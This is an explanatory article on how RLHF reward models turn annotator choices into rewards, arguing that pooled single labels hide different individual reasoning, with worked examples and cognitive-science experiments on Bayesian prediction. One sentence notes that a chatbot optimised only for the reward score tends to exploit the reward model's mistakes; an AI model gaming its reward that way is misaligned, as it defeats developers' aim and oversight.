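# When averaged annotator judgments hide non-Bayesian individuals in reward learning

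## How reward learning turns human choices into a reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers what people want from their choices. It exists because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a tactful email, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of behaviour can be interpreted as choices. For example, a person who switches off a robot has chosen that over letting it continue, and a person who demonstrates a task has chosen one way of doing it over the other available ways. Each choice is evidence about a reward, a number that is higher for outcomes the person wants more.

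The best-known use of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT a usable product. The choices come from annotators, who judge AI outputs, most often by picking the better of two responses. Developers now combine RLHF with several other training methods, and AI models supply many of the judgments. But Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

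### One comparison, from click to trained chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many chatbots. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

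Each record in the dataset, called a preference label, contains only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Some interfaces collect more, such as a rating on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers have usually reduced these ratings to which response was preferred before fitting a model.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. Engineers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. At first the numbers are meaningless. Suppose the untrained model gives the Zuma answer 0.5 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.1. The training rule converts the gap of −0.4 into a 40% probability that an annotator picks Ramaphosa. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, about 0.91. To lower the loss,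 the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the Ramaphosa score rises and the Zuma score falls. The size of the adjustment is proportional to 0.60, the probability the model gave the wrong outcome. Since the same parameters score every response, the adjustment also changes the scores of similar answers.

After many thousands of such adjustments the reward model takes the annotators' place. The chatbot writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's starting behaviour, because a chatbot free to chase the score alone tends to find the reward model's mistakes. With r for the reward, λ for the weight of the penalty and π_ref for the starting chatbot, the best achievable chatbot π* has a simple form, which Raheja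 and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out:

$$\pi^*(\text{response}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{response}) \cdot \exp(r/\lambda)$$

So the size of a reward gap matters as well as its sign. At λ = 1, a response that scores 0.85 above another has its odds against that other response multiplied by e^0.85, or about 2.3. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses this equation in reverse to fit the chatbot straight to the labels, with no separate reward model. It keeps the same assumption about how annotators choose. (Many papers write β for the penalty weight. In what follows β always means something else, a property of the annotator.)

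### The choice formula

The step from a score gap to a probability rests on a model of the person who clicked. The standard one is Boltzmann rationality: a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). For a set of options C,

$$P(\text{choose } c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the higher-reward option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option. As β grows towards infinity, the probability that they choose the best one approaches 1.

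With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. In its original form each item has a positive strength, and A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as exp(β × reward) gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r_A - r_B))}$$

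The right-hand side is the logistic function σ applied to β times the reward gap. If annotators choose A 70% of the time and β = 1, solving for the gap gives ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A rate of 60% gives 0.41, 90% gives 2.20 and 99% gives 4.60, while an even split gives zero. Maximum-likelihood fitting gives the same result. With seven labels for A and three for B, the log-likelihood of a gap d is 7 ln σ(d) + 3 ln(1 − σ(d)), which peaks where σ(d) = 0.7, so d = 0.85.

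Jeon and colleagues derive this S-shaped curve for a person who settles for "good enough". Among all choice rules whose average reward falls a fixed amount short of the best, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, meaning it makes the fewest further assumptions. The larger the shortfall, the lower the β. Economists usually derive the curve differently, and Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) follow their approach in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each annotator has a fixed utility for each response, to which the model adds a random disturbance at the moment of choice, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model. With Gumbel disturbances, this random-utility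 model is therefore equivalent to Boltzmann rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists models of this kind as alternatives to Boltzmann rationality, which is fair for other disturbances.

### Why choices cannot reveal β and the reward scale separately

The two-option formula depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. A 70% choice rate therefore fits a gap of 0.85 with β = 1 and a gap of 8.5 with β = 0.1 equally well. In the second case, the annotator cares a great deal about the difference but chooses erratically. Collecting more choices can't distinguish the two cases, because both predict the same rate on every comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that if β is the same for every comparison, a reward equal to β times the true one fits the data perfectly. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding a constant to every reward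 leaves the gaps unchanged.

Modellers therefore fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which treats a reward as a weighted sum of several qualities, requires the weights to add to one. A separate noise parameter can then be measured, provided the comparisons vary enough across those qualities. Ordinary reward modelling sets β = 1 and lets the scores take whatever size best fits the data.

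This ambiguity is harmless if β is the same everywhere, because the ranking stays the same, but it matters when β varies. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as with a fluent answer that contains a subtle error. Both can produce a split near 50–50, and fitting a single β assigns a small reward gap to both. Choice modellers in economics have the same problem with variation across people instead of items. Hess and Train (2017) point out that one cannot identify differences in scale between people separately from other differences in what they value. Yet according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the usual practice is to fix one β for all annotators, which amounts to treating every departure from the reward as uniform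 random noise.

### The annotator's inference and the learner's

So far we have assumed that the annotator has a reward for each response but doesn't always choose accordingly. Real annotators are often also unsure which response is better. Bayesian inference, a rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, is a natural way to describe this uncertainty.

An annotator who only half follows the news might at first answer the South African question with a 40% chance that Ramaphosa is president and a 60% chance that Zuma is. These starting probabilities are the prior. Then they recall a headline about Ramaphosa at a summit. They would expect to have such a memory with probability 0.7 if he is president and 0.2 if he is not. These two numbers are the likelihood of the evidence under each possibility. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for Ramaphosa and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for Zuma.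 Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives the posterior, which is 70% for Ramaphosa and 30% for Zuma.

This posterior gives Ramaphosa a probability of 70% and Zuma 30%. An annotator who wants to be right as often as possible will choose the Ramaphosa answer every time. Annotators might instead draw a posterior sample, which means picking one possibility with its posterior probability and answering as if it were true. They would then choose the Ramaphosa answer 70% of the time, and a reward model with β = 1 would learn a reward gap of 0.85 between the two answers.

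The learning algorithm can be Bayesian too, and it is easy to confuse its inference with the annotator's. The algorithm's possibilities are reward functions and its evidence is the clicks. Jeon and colleagues write its posterior as

$$P(r \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid r) \cdot P(r)$$

with the Boltzmann formula as the likelihood. Suppose it considers just two rewards, one that puts the Ramaphosa answer 0.85 ahead and one that puts it 0.85 behind, and starts with even odds. One click for Ramaphosa takes the first reward to 70%. Three such clicks from three annotators take it to 93%. None of this touches what the first annotator believes about South Africa, which is still 70–30. (In practice developers rarely carry out the full update, which is intractable for a neural network. They look for the single best-fitting reward.)

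Whether annotators reason in a Bayesian way is a separate question from whether the learner does. The annotators' reasoning enters the learner's inference through the likelihood, the probability of a click given a reward. The standard formula for the likelihood assumes a fixed reward for each option and noise in the choice. It has no term for the annotator's prior, evidence or uncertainty. Under this formula, an annotator who is 70% confident in an answer and samples from that belief is indistinguishable from one who knows the answer but clicks carelessly.

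Researchers have begun to add the person's beliefs to the model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) replaces the true reward in the formula with the person's current estimate, which improves over time, and stresses that Boltzmann rationality alone models a failure to optimise, not learning. Xing starts from an annotator who has a prior over the relevant evidence and incurs a cost for each unit of information taken in. For any given state of the evidence, the choice again follows a logistic curve, with β equal to one over that cost and an added bias towards the option the annotator tends to pick by default. Xing notes that this does not determine the choice rate averaged over states.

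### One label from each of many people

A choice rate can only be measured over repeated choices, and preference datasets contain few repeats. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later pipelines, is typical. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and compared responses, and that most comparisons got a label from only one of them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison and had to discard most of one dataset to get them. MultiPref is unusual in having four labels for each comparison, from a pool of 227 annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) discarded three of the four at random to imitate the data that developers normally have.

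The 70% is an average over comparisons and annotators. Fitting a single label in isolation would drive the reward gap to infinity. The gap stays finite because the reward model scores similar responses with the same parameters, so it averages over comparisons it represents similarly and over the annotators who labeled them. Dong and colleagues write this average as a pooled win probability, the mean of the annotators' individual probabilities of choosing A over B. For a given pair, the expected loss depends on the annotators only through that mean, regardless of who gave which label.

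Developers who pool annotators' judgments in this way rely on assumptions they seldom state. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list three: each person has a preference about the response, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. They doubt the first two, especially for value-laden questions, citing decades of survey research in which people formed an opinion on the spot from whatever considerations came to mind.

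InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, we would expect that rate from either of two kinds of pool. In the first, each annotator chooses randomly, picking the more popular response with 84% probability. In the second, each annotator always makes the same choice when shown the same pair, but 84% favour one response and 16% the other. Bradley-Terry fits the pooled 84% equally well in both cases and returns the same reward. The pooled rate therefore reveals little about individual annotators, and it may look rational without describing any of them.

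## Five kinds of annotator that give the same average

Suppose that 70% of a large pool of annotators choose answer A, which names Ramaphosa, over answer B, which names Zuma. If every annotator were 70% sure that A is right, and each chose the answer more likely to be right, the split would be 100/0 instead of 70/30.

Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, raise this point against a common way of testing psychological models. In their example, a model gives three hypotheses posterior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Rational participants with that posterior should all choose the hypothesis at 0.4. Psychologists instead check whether 30%, 30% and 40% of participants choose the three hypotheses, and treat a match as evidence that people are Bayesian. Eberhardt and Danks list four claims that can't all be true together:

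- People are Bayesian about learning and inference.
- They choose the option with the highest expected utility.
- The experiment gives them all the same prior beliefs and utilities.
- The distribution of their answers matches the posterior.

To explain a 70/30 split among annotators, we have to give up one of the first three claims. We can do this in at least five ways, each describing a different kind of annotator.

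### Who could be behind a 70/30 split

A Bayesian with random errors works out the full posterior, identifies the better answer, A, and then sometimes clicks the other one. To produce a 70/30 split, 30% of the clicks must be wrong, which is a high error rate for a question with two options. Equivalently, 60% of the answers could be blind guesses, half of which land on A. The split would be the same whether the posterior for A was 55% or 99%, so a posterior of 70% would match it only by coincidence.

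The annotators may instead disagree because they have different evidence, without any of them slipping. Seventy percent have evidence that favours Ramaphosa, and 30% have evidence that favours Zuma, such as an old article they remember well. Each of these firm Bayesians picks the answer that is more likely on their own evidence and would make the same choice if asked again. Differences in values have the same effect. GPT-4's answer also advised the user to check a recent source, and annotators who agree on every fact can disagree about whether they want that advice.

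A fresh sampler has the 70% posterior but bases each judgment on one or a few new samples from it. With one sample, this is probability matching, choosing each option as often as it is likely to be right. More samples make the choice more reliable. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) use the binomial distribution to calculate the chance that most of the samples favour A. For three samples and a posterior of 70%, that chance is 78%. A pool of three-sample annotators would therefore split 70/30 if their posterior were only about 64%.

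A held-hypothesis annotator also draws one posterior sample, but uses it to answer many items. Someone who has settled on Zuma will answer every question about South Africa that day as though Zuma were president. When new evidence arrives, the annotator needs a rule for when to drop the hypothesis. Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues show that a simple rule called "Win-Stay, Lose-Sample" can approximate Bayesian inference.

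A rule like this could work as follows in a pool of the half-informed news readers, 40% of whom believe the answer is Ramaphosa and 60% Zuma before they recall the summit headline. Each person keeps their hypothesis with a probability equal to the likelihood of the evidence under it, which is 0.7 for Ramaphosa and 0.2 for Zuma, so 28% of the pool stay with Ramaphosa and 12% with Zuma. The remaining 60% draw again from the new posterior, which adds 42% to Ramaphosa and 18% to Zuma. The totals of 70% and 30% match the posterior exactly, although each person has acted throughout as if certain.

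The remaining kind of annotator may have no posterior, only a few remembered cases and a simple rule. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, 2008) proposes such a rule to explain why crowds predict everyday quantities, such as how long a cake will take to bake, about as well as a Bayesian model does. In this model, a person recalls a few cases, discards any too small to fit the question and reports the smallest one left. If none are left, the person adds a fixed percentage to the number in the question.

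Imagine that a user's cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes. Response A predicts an hour in total and response B predicts 90 minutes. In reality, 45% of cakes take an hour and 55% take 90 minutes. Each annotator remembers two cakes and goes with the shorter time, so only those who remember two 90-minute cakes choose B. They make up 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%, of the pool. The split is 70/30 again, but the posterior isn't 70%. A Bayesian who assumes that the user was equally likely to ask at any moment of the baking would put 55% on an hour. (Being asked at exactly the 45-minute mark is somewhat likelier with the shorter cake.)

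### Two questions about one fact

One answer per person can't distinguish these pools, but two answers per person can help if both depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose a second user wants help with a letter to South Africa's president. Response A opens with "Dear President Ramaphosa" and response B with "Dear President Zuma".

Fresh samplers draw again for the letter, so the chances multiply. They choose A both times in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and B both times in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In the other 42% they contradict themselves, choosing A once and B once. Held-hypothesis annotators answer both items from one draw, so 70% choose A twice and 30% choose B twice. Each item still splits 70/30 in both pools, so a reward model fitted to either pool's labels would learn the same gap of 0.85 for each item.

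The difference grows with more items. On seven items that all depend on who is president, a fresh sampler has an 8% chance of choosing A every time, compared with 70% for a held-hypothesis annotator.

Random errors are also independent from one item to the next, so a Bayesian who makes them looks like a fresh sampler on this test. Firm Bayesians look like held-hypothesis annotators. To tell more of these annotators apart, we need to change the evidence. Suppose everyone reads a news report that raises a 70% posterior to 90%. Such a report is about 3.9 times as likely to appear if Ramaphosa is president as if Zuma is. The table gives the result for pools with only one kind of annotator, assuming one sample per draw and memories that bear on both items in the same way.

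| Annotator | Two items on one fact: A-A / mixed / B-B | Share choosing A after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with random errors | 49% / 42% / 9% | 70% |
| Firm Bayesians who differ | 70% / 0% / 30% | 70% to 100% |
| Fresh sampler | 49% / 42% / 9% | 90% |
| Held-hypothesis annotator | 70% / 0% / 30% | 90% |
| Remembered cases and a simple rule | 70% / 0% / 30% | 70%, unless the report changes which cases people recall |

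The range for firm Bayesians reflects how sure they were to begin with. Only those who favoured Zuma but were less than 79% sure will switch to Ramaphosa. If the disagreement was about values, the report makes no difference. The 70% for Bayesians with random errors assumes a constant error rate. If they make fewer errors when the answer is clearer, the share choosing A will rise for them too, and they will be harder to tell from fresh samplers.

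Real pools are also likely to be mixtures. If half the annotators are fresh samplers and half hold one hypothesis throughout, the pattern over two items is 59.5% A-A, 21% mixed and 19.5% B-B. A pool in which everyone has a 50% chance of redrawing before the next item gives exactly the same pattern. A third item separates the two pools, but only just: 52.2% choose A all three times in the first pool and 50.6% in the second. Memory causes further trouble. An annotator who recalls their first answer and wants to be consistent will look like a held-hypothesis annotator, however they arrived at that answer. (Repeat labels on the same item have this problem in an even stronger form.)

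Agreement with the full Bayesian pattern over both items doesn't show that individuals are weighing the possibilities. The two items depend on one fact, so the correct joint posterior is 70% for A-A and 30% for B-B, and held-hypothesis annotators reproduce it exactly as a group. In *The pigeon as particle filter*, Daw and Courville found a similar result in simulations of animal learning. Each simulated animal held a single guess about how strongly each of two signals predicted food, and treated that guess as certain. After the animals had experienced the two signals together with food, those that gave one signal most of the credit tended to give the other little. Then one signal alone came with food. The animals that had given it little credit were the most surprised, and so the most likely to drop their old guess and start again. As a result, the group's average expectation of food from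 the other signal fell, as exact Bayesian inference would predict, although no individual had tracked its uncertainty.

### Curves that no individual follows

Psychologists have long known about the general problem. In 1956 William Estes worked out when a curve averaged over a group keeps the form of the individual curves. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter on modelling, gives his rule of thumb, which is that the form stays the same if each parameter appears alone or multiplies a quantity that depends only on the independent variable, such as the number of practice trials.

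A quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx², passes this test. If people have different values of a, b and c, the average is another quadratic with the average values. The exponential curve y = a + b·exp(−cx) fails because c is inside the exponent. If one person's memory decays as exp(−0.1x) and another's as exp(−x), their average starts at 1 and falls to 0.64 at x = 1. A single exponential through those two points would fall to 0.01 by x = 10, but the true average there is 0.18. According to *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023), averages of exponential curves tend towards power functions, and averages of power functions tend towards yet another form. This has misled researchers. The textbook chapter describes how a "power law" of practice was popular until Heathcote and colleagues examined individuals and found that an exponential fitted them better.

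Averaging also hides sudden changes. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who performed near chance until a moment of insight, then jumped to nearly perfect accuracy. Because the timing of the jump varied widely between learners, their average accuracy rose gradually. Smith and Ell then studied people learning to sort images by a rule, and aligned their records at the point where each person reached a set level of accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy averaged 55% before that point and 96% after it, with most of the rise between two successive blocks of six trials. They ran another simulation to check that the alignment hadn't created the jump.

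The Boltzmann formula also fails Estes's test. Because β appears inside an exponential, a pool of annotators who each follow the formula needn't follow it as a group. Suppose half the annotators have β = 0.5 and half have β = 4. For a reward gap of 1, they choose the better response 80% of the time on average, as would a single annotator with β = 1.4. For a gap of 3, that single annotator would choose it 98.5% of the time, but the pool would choose it only 91% of the time.

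The reverse can also happen. Suppose each annotator chooses A whenever A's accuracy advantage over B exceeds a personal threshold, and chooses B otherwise. Each annotator's choice curve is then a deterministic step. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution across annotators, the average is exactly a Bradley-Terry curve. The β fitted to this pool measures how much the annotators' thresholds differ, not how reliably any of them chooses.

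The early theory of paired comparisons distinguished variation within one person from variation between people. Psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, presents a law that applies "fundamentally to the judgments of a single observer", who compares each pair often enough to yield a proportion. That proportion describes the variation within one person, but preference datasets mostly contain single judgments from many people.

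### What "non-Bayesian" means for each kind

A person can be "non-Bayesian" in their beliefs, by not weighing the possibilities as the prior and the evidence require, or only in their choices, by having the right beliefs but not picking the best option given those beliefs. As Eberhardt and Danks point out, a Bayesian model of learning covers only how beliefs change with evidence, so predicting a click also requires a rule for choosing.

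Firm Bayesians who differ violate the assumption that everyone has the same priors and utilities. Experimenters try to make that assumption true by using invented cover stories and training participants beforehand. Annotation projects seldom do this, and annotators bring whatever they have read to the task, so these differences are probably the first explanation to consider. Bayesians with random errors also have the right beliefs, and err only in their choices.

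Fresh samplers are harder to classify. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard proposes that a person's probability for an event is roughly how often their mental model of the world would produce that event when sampled. On this view, an annotator who draws Ramaphosa 70% of the time really does assign him a probability of 70%, and is non-Bayesian only in how they choose an answer.

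The departure can still cost money. Suppose a one-sample annotator is offered a 90-cent ticket that pays a dollar if Ramaphosa is president, and later a 90-cent ticket that pays a dollar if Zuma is. If they draw a new sample each time and treat it as true, they will buy the first ticket 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. So 21% of the time they buy both, paying $1.80 for a certain dollar. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and a standard argument for Bayesian updating is that it protects against them. Vul and colleagues reply, in effect, that choosing from few samples can still work better over many decisions, because thinking takes time.

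Icard's view fits less well if we ask annotators how confident they are. An annotator who draws only one sample and counts how many favour Ramaphosa can only report 0% or 100%. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, note that estimates made this way tend to be extreme. So an annotator's clicks can reflect a 70% belief even when their stated confidence does not.

A held-hypothesis annotator draws one hypothesis from the posterior, then treats it as certain and ignores the other possibilities until they draw again. Between draws, the annotator's beliefs are not Bayesian. In Daw and Courville's simplest model, a learner who carries no uncertainty from one trial to the next is overconfident and revises its beliefs too slowly.

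People who rely on remembered cases and a simple rule also depart from Bayes in their beliefs, because of their simple rule rather than their small number of memories. Mozer and colleagues allow that someone could apply Bayes' rule to a small sample, and such a person would be a firm Bayesian with little evidence. The simple rule is to report the smallest remembered case that fits. For small samples, this imitates the Bayesian tilt towards shorter totals, but Mozer and colleagues note that it stops working when the sample is large. Suppose only 30% of cakes took an hour and the rest took 90 minutes. The posterior would then favour 90 minutes by 61% to 39%, but among people who each remembered ten cakes and went with the shortest, 97% would choose the answer that predicts an hour.

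## What experiments show about averages and individuals

The cake question comes from the experiment that began the dispute over whether individuals predict well or only crowds do. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) gave 350 undergraduates a short survey that asked, for example, how long a cake needs in total if it has been baking for 35 minutes, or how much a film will earn if it has taken $10 million so far. Each student answered one question in each of five domains, with the number in it picked at random from five values. After discarding unusable answers, Griffiths and Tenenbaum had between 126 and 197 predictions per domain, or roughly 25 to 40 for each version of the question.

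They compared the median answer with that of an ideal Bayesian. For the prior they used real records, including 5,302 film grosses, 619 cake recipes and the reigns of 126 pharaohs. For the likelihood they assumed that we are equally likely to come across a film, cake or pharaoh at any point in its run. With t for the amount so far and T for the total, this gives

$$P(T \mid t) \propto \frac{P(T)}{T} \quad \text{for } T \geq t$$

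and the Bayesian prediction is the median of this posterior.

The right prediction rule depends on the shape of the prior. Life spans are roughly bell-shaped around 75, so the prediction for a young man hardly depends on his age. Film grosses follow a power law, with P(T) proportional to T^−γ. If a film has taken t so far, the posterior chance that its total exceeds x is (t/x)^γ, which falls to one half at x = 2^(1/γ) × t. The best guess is always the same multiple of t, about 1.5 for real films. Pharaohs' reigns follow an Erlang distribution, with P(T) proportional to T·exp(−T/b). Dividing by T leaves an exponential, whose median is b × ln 2 above t, the years ruled so far. With the historical b of 9.34 years, the prediction is another six and a half years, whether the pharaoh has ruled for one year or 23.

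The students' medians followed all three shapes. In five domains (life spans, film run times, film grosses, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives), Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not distinguish the students' medians from the Bayesian ones, although they had not fitted the model to the answers. The medians for cakes were close to the Bayesian ones. Predictions for pharaohs were too high, apparently because students overestimate how long pharaohs reigned. Another 35 students put the typical reign at 30 years, which implies a b of 17.9, and with that prior the model matches the predictions well. The fit for time spent on hold is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows the true distribution of waiting times and Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the prior that best matched the students' answers.

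A median can't show what any one student did. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, point out that the 2006 medians are equally consistent with each student reporting the median of the posterior and with each reporting a single sample from it. The spread of the answers is more informative. Vul and colleagues compared the answers with the posterior quantile by quantile and found a near-perfect match when they pooled the domains, although answers about life spans were more tightly bunched than the posterior. If the students had all worked out the same best answer and then made small errors, those errors would have had to match the posterior's width in one domain after another.

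### Two remembered cases

Mozer and colleagues reused the 2006 paper's title and added a question, "The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?" Their model of remembered cases and a simple rule is called MinK, for "minimum of k", where k is the number of cases a person recalls. In the model, no individual knows the prior. Someone who recalls deaths at 40, 80 and 84 predicts that a 50-year-old man will live to 80, the lowest remembered age above 50. With k set to just 2, the model matched the students' combined answers more precisely than the Bayesian model did.

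For some priors, the smaller of two remembered values has exactly the same distribution as a Bayesian posterior. Suppose film grosses follow a power law with γ = 2, and a person remembers two films that both earned more than t, the amount earned by the film in question. Each remembered film has a t/x chance of having earned more than x, so the smaller gross exceeds x with probability (t/x)², the same probability as under the Bayesian posterior. A crowd of people who each remember two such films and answer with the smaller gross would therefore produce the same spread of answers as a crowd of posterior samplers, not only the same median.

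The match would no longer hold if each person remembered more films. With ten films instead of two, the smallest gross exceeds x with probability (t/x)^10. For a film that has grossed $10 million so far, the median answer would drop from $14.1 million to $10.7 million, and the range containing the middle half of answers would narrow from $11.5–20 million to $10.3–11.5 million.

Mozer and colleagues argued from the spread of the real answers that each student had relied on very few cases. This argument doesn't require the minimum rule. Anyone who builds up a good picture of the posterior from a large sample, and reports its median, will nearly agree with everyone else who does the same. The students disagreed a lot. Mozer and colleagues wrote that if the data had called for 20 cases per person they would not have thought the story very different from the Bayesian one, but that two cases made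 it a different kind of theory. (Vul and colleagues reject this distinction.)

The evidence for exactly two remembered cases is weaker. Lewandowsky and colleagues note that Mozer's group also tried rules that approach correct Bayesian inference as k grows, and that the choice of k affected the fit of those rules less. They also object to the percentage that people in the model add when every remembered case is too small. For large t, the Bayesian predictions are also straight lines, so a straight-line guess with an adjustable slope can closely match them. A single percentage for every domain fitted life spans very badly, and Mozer and colleagues recommended a separate one for them. But a person who knows to add little to an old man's age and a lot to a film's takings already knows something about the two distributions.

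### Feeding people their own answers

Lewandowsky and colleagues wanted to test individuals. This is difficult with an ordinary set of repeated questions because MinK's predictions depend on which cases a person remembers, which nobody can observe. So they used iterated learning, a procedure in which the answer to one question determines the next. Researchers first used it to study how languages change as each generation learns from the speech of the previous one.

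Thirty-five people in Western Australia and Louisiana each answered 160 questions, 20 in each of eight domains, in mixed order. The first question in each domain used one of five preset values for the amount so far. For each later question, a computer picked that amount at random between zero and the person's previous answer in that domain.

Someone might answer questions about baking times using only two remembered cakes, one that took 60 minutes and one that took 90. If the first question says a cake has been in the oven for 70 minutes, they answer 90. The number in the next question can fall anywhere between 0 and 90, and with probability two-thirds it is below 60, so they answer 60. Every later question is then about a cake that has baked for less than 60 minutes, and they answer 60 for the rest of the experiment. The chance of still answering 90 after five such questions is 1 in 243.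 Plotting their later answers against the numbers in the questions gives a flat line. In simulations by Lewandowsky and colleagues, at least 94% of simulated people with two fixed memories produced this flat line after ten questions in every domain except film grosses, where 77% did.

Posterior samplers behave very differently. Suppose a person's latest answer T happens to be a draw from the prior. The computer picks t uniformly below it, which is just how the Bayesian model assumes that we come across cakes in real life. The person then draws a new total T′ from the posterior given t. The probability of any particular T′ is

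$$\sum_t P(T' \mid t) \sum_T P(t \mid T)\,P(T) = \sum_t P(T' \mid t)\,P(t) = P(T')$$

so the new answer is a draw from the prior too. Griffiths and Kalish had already proved that, under mild conditions, the answers settle into this distribution wherever the chain starts. A person's answers in the second half of the chain should therefore look like a list of real baking times.

The procedure also distinguishes samplers from people who always report their best guess. With a prior centred on 75 and a standard deviation of 16 years, the posterior median for a life span is never below about 71. Someone who always reports the median will therefore never predict a life span below that, although about 40% of the life spans in the prior are shorter.

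The real answers settled within one to four questions, according to the statistical test that Lewandowsky and colleagues used. The researchers set aside marriages and waiting times because they had no suitable record of the true values, so the table shows the other six domains. The slopes come from straight lines fitted to each person's last ten answers. "Misfit" is the typical distance between the quantiles of the answers and the model's quantiles, in the units of the domain (millions of dollars, years, lines or minutes).

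| Domain | Mean slope | People with no upward slope (of 35) | Misfit of posterior sampling | Misfit of two fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film grosses | 0.86 | 1 | 34.6 | 125.2 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 0.82 | 3 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Poem lengths | 0.65 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Cake baking times | 0.22 | 5 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Life spans | 0.22 | 9 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Film run times | 0.13 | 16 | 10.7 | 18.6 |

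For films, pharaohs and poems, hardly anyone gave the flat line that a fixed memory requires. The last two rows, life spans and run times, are weaker evidence because a Bayesian's predictions there are also nearly flat until t approaches the average. The evidence from the overall distributions is more mixed. Two fixed cases fit them slightly better than posterior sampling did for poems and life spans, so in those two domains only the individual slopes count against a fixed memory.

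Lewandowsky and colleagues concede that their results fit any model in which people draw a new posterior sample for each question, even if they consult only a few memories each time. In one such model they sketch, a person has a large store of remembered cakes and retrieves a different few for each question. The person discards cakes whose baking times are too short and chooses one of the rest with probability proportional to one over its baking time. For example, someone asked about a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes might retrieve a 60-minute cake and a 90-minute cake. They would then answer 60 with probability 60% and 90 with probability 40%. If the store were reasonably large, Lewandowsky and colleagues could not have distinguished this person from a full Bayesian who samples.

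So the experiment refuted the claim that people know only two cases, but not the claim that they use only two at a time. In the power-law example above, someone who recalled two new films for every question and took the smaller value would even draw exact posterior samples. Lewandowsky and colleagues reject using repeated draws to rescue MinK, because the model was meant to describe an individual with very little knowledge. That is a fair criticism of MinK, but it is not evidence against the possibility that people know many cases and use only a few for each answer.

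Lewandowsky and colleagues inferred both the prior and the way people choose an answer from the same responses in the chains. They acknowledge that a different prior combined with a different way of choosing could produce the same data. Their reading is the natural one where the results closely match real-world records, but the results don't match everywhere. In a later study, Rachel Stephens and colleagues used the same procedure in Australia and China, and Lewandowsky describes the results in the Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs*. Both groups predicted the length of pharaohs' reigns well. But the Chinese participants predicted too few stops for bus routes in Beijing, which they knew, and Australians made the same mistake about public transport in their own city. Stephens and colleagues suggest that people can recall a number for how long a king might rule,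 but seldom count bus stops. Asking more people doesn't remove a shared error like this from the average.

### One rule for many items

Category learning is a better test of whether people hold on to a hypothesis than questions about everyday quantities are, because every later judgment depends on the same rule. Each everyday question is about a different film or cake, so people have no reason to carry an answer over from one to the next.

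*A Rational Analysis of Rule-Based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) illustrates its model with objects that have four features, each either 0 or 1. Learners study five members of category A and four members of category B, and then classify objects they haven't seen. The rules "A if the first feature is 0" and "A if the third feature is 0" are each correct for seven of the nine training objects. A longer rule that combines all four features is correct for all nine. The model assigns each possible rule a posterior probability, which is higher for rules that are short and have few exceptions. At a setting that tolerates exceptions, the two simple rules are the most probable, at 23% each.

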